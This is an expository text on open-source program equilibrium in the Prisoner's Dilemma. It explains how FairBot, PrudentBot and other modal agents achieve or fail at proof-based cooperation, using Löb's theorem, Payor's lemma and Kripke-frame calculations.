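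This removes the need for identical texts. Two players can express "I will cooperate if the other does" in different ways, and mutual cooperation will still be a coherent outcome. But mutual defection is coherent too, because if both defect, neither player's condition for cooperating is met, so the strategies alone do not determine which outcome occurs. The same ambiguity arose when both players committed to matching the other's move, and comparing source code had avoided it. Some pairs of strategies, such as one that matches and one that mismatches, have no coherent outcome at all. Van der Hoek and colleagues give a condition under which exactly one exists, but they also show that deciding whether any exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in all large cases.

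A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot, for example, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

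## How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot as a rule that cooperates if a formal proof exists that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The rule is idealised because it sets no limit on the length of the proof, whereas a real program would have to stop searching at some point. The statement FairBot tries to prove mentions its own source code, which it can obtain in the same way that CliqueBot obtains its own.

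FairBot finds a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, because CooperateBot's code ignores its input and always cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates and gets a payoff of 3. DefectBot's code always defects, so FairBot finds no such proof and defects. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it and FairBot defect against each other.

FairBot is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. If FairBot cooperates, there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and by soundness the opponent does. FairBot therefore never gets the payoff of 0. Without soundness, this guarantee can fail. For example, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a FairBot using it would cooperate with DefectBot.

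It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. The two programs follow their rule if they both cooperate and proofs of their cooperation exist, or if they both defect and no such proofs exist. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes what looks like an infinite regress, in which each program waits to prove something about the other while the other does the same. But a proof, unlike a simulation, can establish what a program does without running it, so the outcome depends on whether a proof of cooperation exists.

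### Proofs about proofs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precise symbolic language. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, one rule lets us infer χ from φ and φ → χ ("if φ, then χ"). Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can search for one by checking every possible text in order of length.

FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express claims about programs, because text can be encoded as numbers, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. Source code and the record of each step a program takes are both text, so "this program cooperates with that one" translates into a statement of arithmetic. Proofs are also text, so "φ has a proof in PA" becomes the statement that some number encodes a valid proof of φ. Logicians write this statement as □φ.

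Levine distinguishes □φ from PA ⊢ φ, which is a claim made from outside the system that a proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, so it can itself appear in a proof. Three rules connect the two:

- **Necessitation:** if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. A proof of φ is a finite text, and PA can verify that it is a proof.
- **Distribution:** PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Putting a proof of φ → χ together with a proof of φ gives a proof of χ.
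- **Internal necessitation:** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA can prove that whatever has a proof also has a proof that it has one.

PA does not prove □φ → φ for every φ, although anyone who trusts PA believes it. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* gives the example of 2 + 2 = 5. Because PA proves this sentence false, "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 has no proof". This means that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

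### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem settles exactly when PA can prove □φ → φ:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The theorem is surprising because its hypothesis seems to provide no evidence for φ. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement "If Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in PA, then it is true" sounds like a truism, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove this statement only if it can prove the conjecture itself. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is a false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5.

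Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* contrasts this question with Gödel's earlier work on a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, which Gödel showed to be unprovable if PA is consistent. Henkin's sentence could apparently be true and provable, or false and unprovable, but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is always provable. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is a sentence of this kind, because FairBot's rule makes it true exactly when it has a proof.

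The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that says, in effect, "if this sentence has a proof, then φ":

PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ),

where ↔ means "if and only if". Such a sentence exists for every φ, by the same method that lets a program contain its own text. The proof then takes ten lines, each of which PA can prove.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Definition of ψ |
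| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation, from 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution, used twice, from 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □□ψ | Internal necessitation |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | From 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □φ → φ | Hypothesis of the theorem |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | From 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | Definition of ψ, from 7 |
| 9 | □ψ | Necessitation, from 8 |
| 10 | φ | From 7 and 9 |

The first five lines show, without using the hypothesis, that if ψ has a proof, so does φ. Together with the hypothesis, this implies that if ψ has a proof, φ is true. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ, and φ follows.

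The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" seems to prove any φ. Löb's argument avoids the paradox because ψ refers to provability instead of truth, so getting from "φ has a proof" to φ requires line 6, which PA can prove only for some sentences.

### Cooperation between two FairBots

Suppose first that both players submit the same FairBot, and let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves from the code that FairBot cooperates if F has a proof, so PA ⊢ □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ F, so a proof of F exists and both programs cooperate.

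One sentence describes both programs here, which Barasz and colleagues call a tidy logical accident. They give a second derivation for two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The symbol ∧ means "and". PA again proves every line.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | Code of FairBot 2 |
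| 2 | □B → A | Code of FairBot 1 |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | From 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | From 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, from 5 |

PA therefore proves both A and B. FairBot 1 finds the proof of B, FairBot 2 finds the proof of A, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it earlier in an unpublished draft. More recently, Duclaux and colleagues formalised cooperation of this kind in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Levine, their software also writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs automatically.

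Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues this in two steps. First, the two programs cooperate, which follows from Löb's theorem. Second, neither player gains by submitting a different program. Suppose Row submits FairBot. If Column's program cooperates, Column gets at most 3. If it defects, so does FairBot, and Column gets 1. If it randomises, there is no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects and Column gets at most 1. Column therefore cannot do better than the 3 it gets by also submitting FairBot.

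Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot does not require the players to agree on a text beforehand, because Column's version can differ from Row's. Each player gets 3 whichever versions they pick.

### Why the programs do not prove defection

Barasz and colleagues attribute the outcome to the programs' positive criterion for action, since Löb's theorem does not itself favour cooperation. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Mutual defection would therefore require that no such proof exist, but Löb's theorem guarantees that one does.

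Slepnev, writing as Cousin it in *AI cooperation in practice*, had posed a simpler puzzle of the same kind. A program searches for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. The program returns 1. Its code ensures that if it finds a proof that it returns 1, it will return 1, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists. If the program searched first for a proof that it returns 2, it would return 2 by the same argument.

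Reversing FairBot's default gives a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. With a limit on proof length, this program is known as CupodBot. When two such programs meet, let A mean "program 1 defects" and B mean "program 2 defects". Lines 1 and 2 of the derivation still hold, and so do all the lines after them. Both programs therefore find a proof that the other defects, so they both defect and get 1 each, even though they cooperate by default.

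The reversed program also does badly against FairBot, getting 0 while FairBot gets 5. The reversed program cooperates only if there is no proof in PA that FairBot defects. But PA cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof unless PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that one lacks a proof would prove PA's consistency. PA therefore cannot prove that the reversed program cooperates, and FairBot defects. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects either, because FairBot defects only when a proof is missing, so the reversed program cooperates.

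Making a statement true whenever it has a proof is therefore useful only if the statement describes a good outcome. A commenter discussing *Comparing Payor & Löb*, an essay on two routes to cooperation by proof, calls doing this for a bad outcome "harmful fatalism".

### Which differences the programs tolerate

FairBot's cooperation is robust in the sense that it depends on what the opponent's code does, not on how it is written. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they have different variable names and comments, use different programming languages, or encode proofs as numbers in different ways. *AI cooperation in practice* includes the example of a program written by humans meeting one built by extraterrestrials. The derivation requires of the code only that PA can prove lines 1 and 2.

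The programs don't even have to use the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which one FairBot searches for proofs in PA with an added axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the other in PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both accept every proof in PA. So if PA proved that both programs cooperate, each would find the proof it needs. PA can prove this from the programs' code, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), where □ still refers to proofs in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, and both programs can use that proof.

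The FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent can still be exploited, because its added axiom is false. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5 and defects otherwise. Since PA is consistent, the opponent defects. But the false axiom implies that PA proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5, so this FairBot finds a proof of the false statement that the opponent cooperates. It therefore cooperates and gets 0. Two programs can thus cooperate even if they use different proof systems, but each is safe against other opponents only if its own system is sound.

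*Comparing Payor & Löb* calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem very fragile, because it can depend on the strength of the players' proof systems. The criticism mainly concerns a more general procedure, in which a program considers what it can prove about the result of each possible action and takes the action with the best provable result. The criticism does not apply to the two FairBots above, whose proof systems both contain PA, but it means that the tolerance Barasz and colleagues found for FairBot may not extend to every program that reasons by proof.

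### Whether the reasoning is circular

The proof that both programs cooperate does not assume that either one does, even though each program's decision depends on the other's. FairBot 1 cooperates because it has a proof that FairBot 2 will cooperate, and that proof relies on FairBot 2 cooperating once it has a proof about FairBot 1. But lines 1 and 2 are conditional statements about code. "If a proof of A exists, FairBot 2 cooperates" is true whether or not such a proof exists, just as "if someone presses the switch, the light comes on" is true even if nobody presses it. Löb's theorem turns these conditionals into a finite proof of A ∧ B, which the programs then only have to find.

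The proof gives little insight into why the programs should cooperate. For two cooperating programs, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) interprets ψ as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate", but acknowledges that such an abstract sentence is hard to relate to the agents themselves. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* argues that programs should reason about how their own actions affect the opponent, determine that mutual cooperation is possible, and choose it for that reason, and that Löb's theorem does not model this reasoning well.

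FairBot can fairly be criticised as a model of rational choice because it never compares payoffs or considers what would happen if it defected. Its behaviour shows that cooperation can be stable between programs with different code, but it doesn't show that a player who reasoned about consequences would cooperate.

### Payor's lemma

A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation and comes closer to this kind of reasoning. It states:

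If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Andrew Critch explains the lemma in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* by letting x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy, and the conclusion is that the group cooperates.

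For two players, the lemma suggests a different program from FairBot, which looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. The new program looks for a proof that if the program itself provably cooperates, then the opponent cooperates. Let A mean "program 1 cooperates" and B mean "program 2 cooperates". Program 1 cooperates exactly when □(□A → B) holds, and program 2 cooperates exactly when □(□B → A) holds. The following argument shows that two such programs cooperate.

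| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → (□B → A) | If A is true, so is any conditional that ends in A |
| 2 | □A → □(□B → A) | Necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | □(□B → A) → B | Code of program 2 |
| 4 | □A → B | From 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□A → B) | Necessitation, from 4 |
| 6 | A | Code of program 1, from 5 |

The same argument with the programs' roles swapped proves B. The same six lines also prove Payor's lemma if we replace both A and B with x, and the appeals to code with the lemma's hypothesis. The argument needs neither ψ nor internal necessitation. Critch estimates that it takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

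With no limit on proof length, the new program cooperates under exactly the same condition as FairBot, which is that the opponent provably cooperates. It is therefore not exploitable, even though its test looks easier to pass than FairBot's. Suppose program 1 cooperates, so that a proof of □A → B exists. PA can verify that proof and then prove A from program 1's code. By necessitation, □A is also provable, and together with □A → B this proves B. Conversely, if B is provable, then so is □A → B, so program 1 cooperates.

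The test still troubled readers of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that A has no proof would therefore make program 1 cooperate whatever the opponent did. If PA is consistent, this never happens, because PA cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof. One commenter suggested that the construction may work only because "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out".

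Payor came to doubt that he had avoided Löb's theorem. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, he remarks that his method can also prove the theorem and that the core mechanism is much the same. The lemma may still be more useful than the theorem when players are uncertain. A player can think its belief about x is very probably accurate and still consider x unlikely, so Löb's theorem has no straightforward counterpart for probabilities. *Payor's Lemma* describes a probabilistic version of the lemma as possible but not established.

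The new program and FairBot cooperate under the same condition, so both cooperate with CooperateBot and get 3, when they could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

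## Modal agents, defined by what they can prove

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a family of programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler agents. Because of this restriction, we can work out how any two modal agents will play without searching for proofs, and we can ask whether one modal agent is best.

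Write [Z(X)] for the statement "Z cooperates with X". An agent X is modal if there are simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

The formula can use □ and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", but every statement about a move must be inside a □. A modal agent can therefore respond to whether there is a proof that Z cooperates, but not directly to whether Z cooperates.

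The agents Y₁, …, Yₙ are third parties that aren't playing, but X's move can depend on how Z would treat them. To prevent circular definitions, each modal agent has a rank. An agent that refers to no third parties has rank 0, and any other agent's rank must be higher than the rank of every third party it refers to. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, whose formulas are "true", "false" and □[Z(FairBot)], have rank 0. PrudentBot refers to DefectBot, so its rank is 1.

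Modal agents are idealised in that they can consult an oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof, however long. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) describe them this way in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the same work.

### Why every match has a definite outcome

When two modal agents meet, each one's move depends on what is provable about the other's. Let x mean that the first agent cooperates and y that the second does. For two FairBots, the code gives x ↔ □y and y ↔ □x.

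Without the boxes, such equations can have more than one solution or none, like commitments to match or mismatch the other's move. Two matchers give x ↔ y, which has two solutions. A matcher and a mismatcher give x ↔ y and y ↔ ¬x (where ¬ means "not"), which have no solution.

The boxes remove both problems, by a theorem of Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), which studies □ on its own. Suppose that x appears in a formula φ(x) only inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem states that there is a formula ψ, not containing x, such that GL proves

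ψ ↔ φ(ψ),

and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. For two FairBots, substituting one equation into the other gives x ↔ □□x, and the only solution is "true". Both therefore cooperate, as Löb's theorem had already shown.

If the agents refer to third parties, we must first work out the agents' moves against those third parties. Those matches may involve further third parties, but the ranks fall at every step, so the process ends. According to *A primer on provability logic*, a computer program can find the fixed points.

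The solution depends only on the two agents' formulas, so rewriting an agent's code without changing its formula never changes the outcome. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a modal agent responds only to its opponent's behaviour. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every agent. A modal agent makes the same move against both, because each statement its formula uses about one is provably equivalent to the corresponding statement about the other.

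CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent. It cooperates with itself but defects against a differently worded program that also cooperates only with CliqueBot's exact text, even though the two programs make the same move against every opponent.

Modal agents look only for proofs about particular moves, so they don't need to decide whether two programs behave alike, which no program can do in general.

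### Calculating the outcome on a chain of worlds

A method that goes back to the logician Saul Kripke finds the fixed point with a simple table. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the method to answering a question in ordinary logic with a truth table instead of a written proof.

Imagine a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world, every statement about the match is either true or false, and the ordinary connectives have their usual meaning. The rule for □ is:

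□φ holds at world n exactly when φ holds at every world below n.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement that begins with □ holds at world 0. This includes □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5. World 0 therefore represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything.

Higher-numbered worlds represent less drastic failures of consistency. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. If all these systems are consistent, no numbered world describes the actual situation, and an agent's actual move is the one it makes in every sufficiently high-numbered world.

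The table applies the rule to FairBot, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |

FairBot cooperates at a world if its opponent cooperates at every lower world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so FairBot cooperates there with any opponent. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate at world 0, so both cooperate at world 1, and so on at every higher world. DefectBot defects at world 0, so FairBot defects against it from world 1 onwards.

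The same table shows what is provable. PA proves a statement about a match between modal agents exactly when the statement holds at every world, and PA+n proves it exactly when it holds at world n and every higher world. FairBot cooperates with itself at every world, so PA proves that it does. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at world 0 and defects at every higher world, so PA+1 proves that it defects but PA does not.

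The calculation always ends. Going up the chain, a □ statement can change from true to false but never back, because the world that made it false is below every later world. A match involves only finitely many □ statements, so the changes eventually stop. Once no □ statement changes between one world and the next, none will change again and the moves are final. Moves that are the same at two successive worlds may not be final, because a □ statement may have changed without yet affecting a move.

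LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that does these calculations. Deciding what GL proves can take a very long time for long formulas, but *A primer on provability logic* reports that the program was fast enough to check the examples in the original paper. The program also helped to find PrudentBot. In their LessWrong announcement, Barasz and colleagues recalled that an earlier candidate, Masquerade, had failed to cooperate with the original FairBot, and that they found nothing better until they had the program.

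### Why FairBot is hard to improve

Changing FairBot to require a proof that "my opponent cooperates if and only if I do" doesn't stop it from cooperating with CooperateBot. Since CooperateBot always cooperates, that statement is equivalent to "I cooperate". The new program therefore cooperates if it can prove that it cooperates, so by Löb's theorem it cooperates.

The statement "if I defect, the opponent defects" is true whenever the program cooperates, because "I defect" is then false. It therefore doesn't describe what would happen if the program defected.

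Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. The formula of a rank-0 agent X has only one input, the statement that the opponent cooperates with X. If FairBot cooperates with X, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. The input is then provably true against both FairBot and CooperateBot, so X must make the same move against both. If X cooperates with FairBot, it therefore cooperates with CooperateBot too.

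Some rank-0 agents defect against CooperateBot, but they fail to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. One reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues suggested a program that defects if PA is inconsistent, and otherwise cooperates if PA proves that its own move will be the same as its opponent's. Two copies cooperate from world 1 onwards. Against CooperateBot, the program defects at world 0 while its opponent cooperates, so PA cannot prove that their moves are the same, and the program defects at every later world. FairBot also defects against the program, because the program defects at world 0 and so PA cannot prove that it cooperates.

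The reader blamed this on FairBot, arguing that a FairBot with an inconsistent proof system would cooperate with everyone, so a program is right to defect in that case, yet FairBot punishes it for doing so. The reply was that a good theory of decision should achieve cooperation with FairBot. The theorem shows that a rank-0 agent has to choose between the two aims, but it doesn't establish which one matters more.

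### PrudentBot

PrudentBot avoids this choice by asking about a third party. It cooperates with an opponent Z if it passes two tests:

- PA proves that Z cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot.

Proving something in PA+1 is the same as proving in PA that it follows from PA's consistency, ¬□⊥. PrudentBot's formula is therefore

□[Z(PrudentBot)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(DefectBot)]).

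The table gives the results at worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3, after which nothing changes. In the last column, PrudentBot's payoff comes first.

| Opponent | Its move against DefectBot | Second test | Its move against PrudentBot | PrudentBot's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C, C, C | pass, pass, fail, fail | C, C, C, C | C, C, D, D | 5, 0 |
| DefectBot | D, D, D, D | pass at all | D, D, D, D | C, D, D, D | 1, 1 |
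| FairBot | C, D, D, D | pass at all | C, C, C, C | C, C, C, C | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | C, D, D, D | pass at all | C, C, C, C | C, C, C, C | 3, 3 |

CooperateBot always passes the first test, so PrudentBot's move depends only on the second. The conditional inside that test, "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot", holds at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. It fails at world 1, where PA is consistent and CooperateBot still cooperates. The □ in front requires the conditional to hold at every lower world, so the test passes at worlds 0 and 1, where PrudentBot cooperates, and fails from world 2 onwards, where it defects.

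DefectBot passes the second test but fails the first from world 1 onwards. Another PrudentBot's second test depends on PrudentBot's moves in this match, so the second row has to come before the fourth.

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent, so it passes PrudentBot's second test at every world. Only the first test remains, so each agent cooperates if it is provable that the other does. These are the same equations as for two FairBots, so both agents cooperate. The same argument applies to two PrudentBots.

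For the same reasons as with FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, and two PrudentBots are in program equilibrium.

### Why the second test needs a stronger system

Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA, but PA+1 can prove it in this case because PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom.

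If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would never cooperate with a modal agent. Every □ statement is true at world 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against all opponents. If that move is to cooperate, PA can't prove that the agent defects against DefectBot, and if it is to defect, PA can't prove that the agent cooperates with PrudentBot. Every modal agent would therefore fail one of the tests, and the weakened PrudentBot would defect even against itself.

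PA+1 is just strong enough for the opponents in the table, but not for every opponent with which cooperation is possible. One exception is a FairBot that looks for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. It cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects only from world 2 onwards. PA+1 therefore cannot prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot and this FairBot defect against each other. The original FairBot would cooperate with this modified version.

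The remedy is to use a much stronger system for the second test, such as PA+100. According to Barasz and colleagues, two PrudentBots cooperate if the system each uses for its second test can prove the consistency of the system the other uses for its first. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with one that uses PA and PA+1, and even with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. One that uses PA and PA+1 does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. A stronger second test doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, since the first test still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates. Strengthening the second test has no obvious drawback as long as proofs can be any length.

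PrudentBot uses the opponent's move against DefectBot as a proxy for whether the opponent would defect if PrudentBot did. The proxy fails for an opponent that defects against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperates with every other program. This opponent passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 3, although it would have got 5 by defecting.

### Whether to defect against CooperateBot

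Barasz and colleagues argue that we treat programs too much like people if we see it as a virtue that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of taking advantage of an opponent that trusts everyone. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus is very unlikely to mutate, but if it did, it could put its host in hospital and have a small chance of causing a large outbreak there. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to cooperate with the virus by going out and spreading it.

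They call the example facetious, but it has a serious point. Many natural processes don't respond to predictions of what a player will do, and almost any of them could count as CooperateBot in a suitably described dilemma. A player who cooperated with all of them would keep giving things up and get nothing in return. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense. If the host cared about the virus as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would no longer be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

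This last point answers most of the moral objection. The numbers 5 and 3 are supposed to reflect everything the player cares about, including sympathy for the opponent. Someone who would feel bad about exploiting a trusting person values that outcome at less than 5. A player who really values it at 5 does better by defecting in a single match against CooperateBot.

Defecting against CooperateBot can lower a program's score against other opponents, because they can read its source code too. A reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues described a series of programs that begins with CooperateBot at level 0. The program at each higher level simulates its opponent against the program one level below and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the level-1 program defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot defects in return. The same happens at every higher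 level, so PrudentBot scores 5 against CooperateBot and 1 against each of the other programs.

A program that defected only at level 0 would get 5 at level 0, 0 at level 1 and 3 at every level from 2 upwards, while one that always cooperated would get 3 at every level. Which program does best depends on how common each opponent is. Barasz and colleagues were content with PrudentBot's choice because they expected CooperateBots to occur naturally and programs that punish defection against CooperateBot to be rare. That expectation seems reasonable for viruses and rocks, but less so for a tournament whose entrants know that others will test how they treat CooperateBot.

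Another reader asked what happens in a large population where successful programs multiply. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 3 in every match, the same as everyone else, so CooperateBots can become more common by chance. Let c be their share of the population. A newly arrived DefectBot gets 5 from CooperateBots and 1 from FairBots, which averages 1 + 4c. Once c exceeds 1/2, this is more than the 3 that FairBots get, and DefectBots spread. A population of identical CliqueBots doesn't have this problem, since any program with different source code gets at most 1 against them.

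PrudentBots are a partial defence because they defect against CooperateBots. They score 5 against each CooperateBot and leave it with 0, so they do better than FairBots whenever CooperateBots are present. But when there are no CooperateBots, FairBots do just as well as PrudentBots and can gradually replace them, so too few PrudentBots may remain to keep cooperation stable.

### Why no modal agent is best

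PrudentBot improves on FairBot against CooperateBot, which raises the question of whether any modal agent is best. Among programs in general, none does at least as well as every other against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. Modal agents can't respond to an opponent's text in this way, but Barasz and colleagues found similar obstacles to a best modal agent.

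**TrollBot** cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition and gets 3 against TrollBot. TrollBot defects against any program that defects against DefectBot, so that program gets at most 1. Every unexploitable program is in this group, because it must defect against DefectBot. TrollBot also defects against DefectBot, so it doesn't cooperate with itself. No sensible player would submit TrollBot, but because it exists, no unexploitable agent can do at least as well as every other agent against every opponent.

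TrollBot is one case of a general problem. If two modal agents ever make different moves against the same modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Arbital's *Modal combat*, a tutorial on these agents, is therefore wrong to claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. Suppose an opponent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other agent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 3 against this opponent because it cooperates with CooperateBot, while PrudentBot gets 1 because it defects against CooperateBot.

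A weaker standard would ignore such rewards and punishments, and require only that an agent make the best move against each opponent, given how that opponent will treat it. Modal agents can't meet this standard either. The counterexample is **JustBot**, which cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. The best response is to cooperate with FairBot, for a payoff of 3, and defect against JustBot, for a payoff of 5. A program can do this by cooperating only with the exact text of FairBot.

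No modal agent can exploit JustBot, although some other programs can. FairBot and JustBot both cooperate with an opponent exactly when there is a proof that it cooperates with FairBot. They are therefore behaviourally equivalent, and a modal agent has to treat them alike.

**WaitFairBot** shows that an agent can distinguish its opponents only so far up the chain of worlds. For each number K, there is a version that cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues state that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They left out the proof because of its length, but the chain of worlds gives a short argument.

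At worlds 0 to K, PA+K is inconsistent, so WaitFairBot defects against everyone. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from some world n onwards, and choose K to be at least n. X's move at world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot and DefectBot make the same moves, so X defects at world K, as it would against DefectBot. WaitFairBot cooperates at a later world only if X cooperates at world K and every world in between, so it never cooperates with X.

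Mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot is possible, since CooperateBot achieves it with every version. For any particular K, a FairBot that looks for proofs in PA+(K+1) also achieves it with that version and cannot be exploited. But each such FairBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with versions that have a sufficiently larger K.

A reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues added UnfairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. PA would have to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot, but the agent makes the same move against both at world 0.

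A more modest definition of the best modal agent may still be possible. Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot is good enough against the opponents it is likely to meet, because TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not turn this into a formal criterion. They also suggest letting agents reason about all programs of some kind, for example to check whether an opponent is unexploitable. Modal formulas cannot express this kind of reasoning. A later note on Arbital is more pessimistic and concludes that the evidence is against any deeply useful form of optimality for these agents.

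### From one play to many

These results concern a single play, but FairBot is easy to extend to ten rounds. In each round, the extended program cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate in that round, given the moves so far. The argument for two FairBots applies separately to every round and every possible history, so two extended FairBots cooperate in all ten rounds, including the last, as two CliqueBots do, and get 30 each. Neither player could gain by submitting another program, because the extended FairBot never cooperates in a round where its opponent defects.

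Extending PrudentBot in the same way works badly. In round 1, tit for tat cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot would treat it like CooperateBot and defect. Tit for tat would retaliate in round 2, PrudentBot would defect again because it could no longer prove that its opponent would cooperate, and both would defect for the rest of the game. PrudentBot would get 5 + 9 = 14. It would have got 27 + 5 = 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

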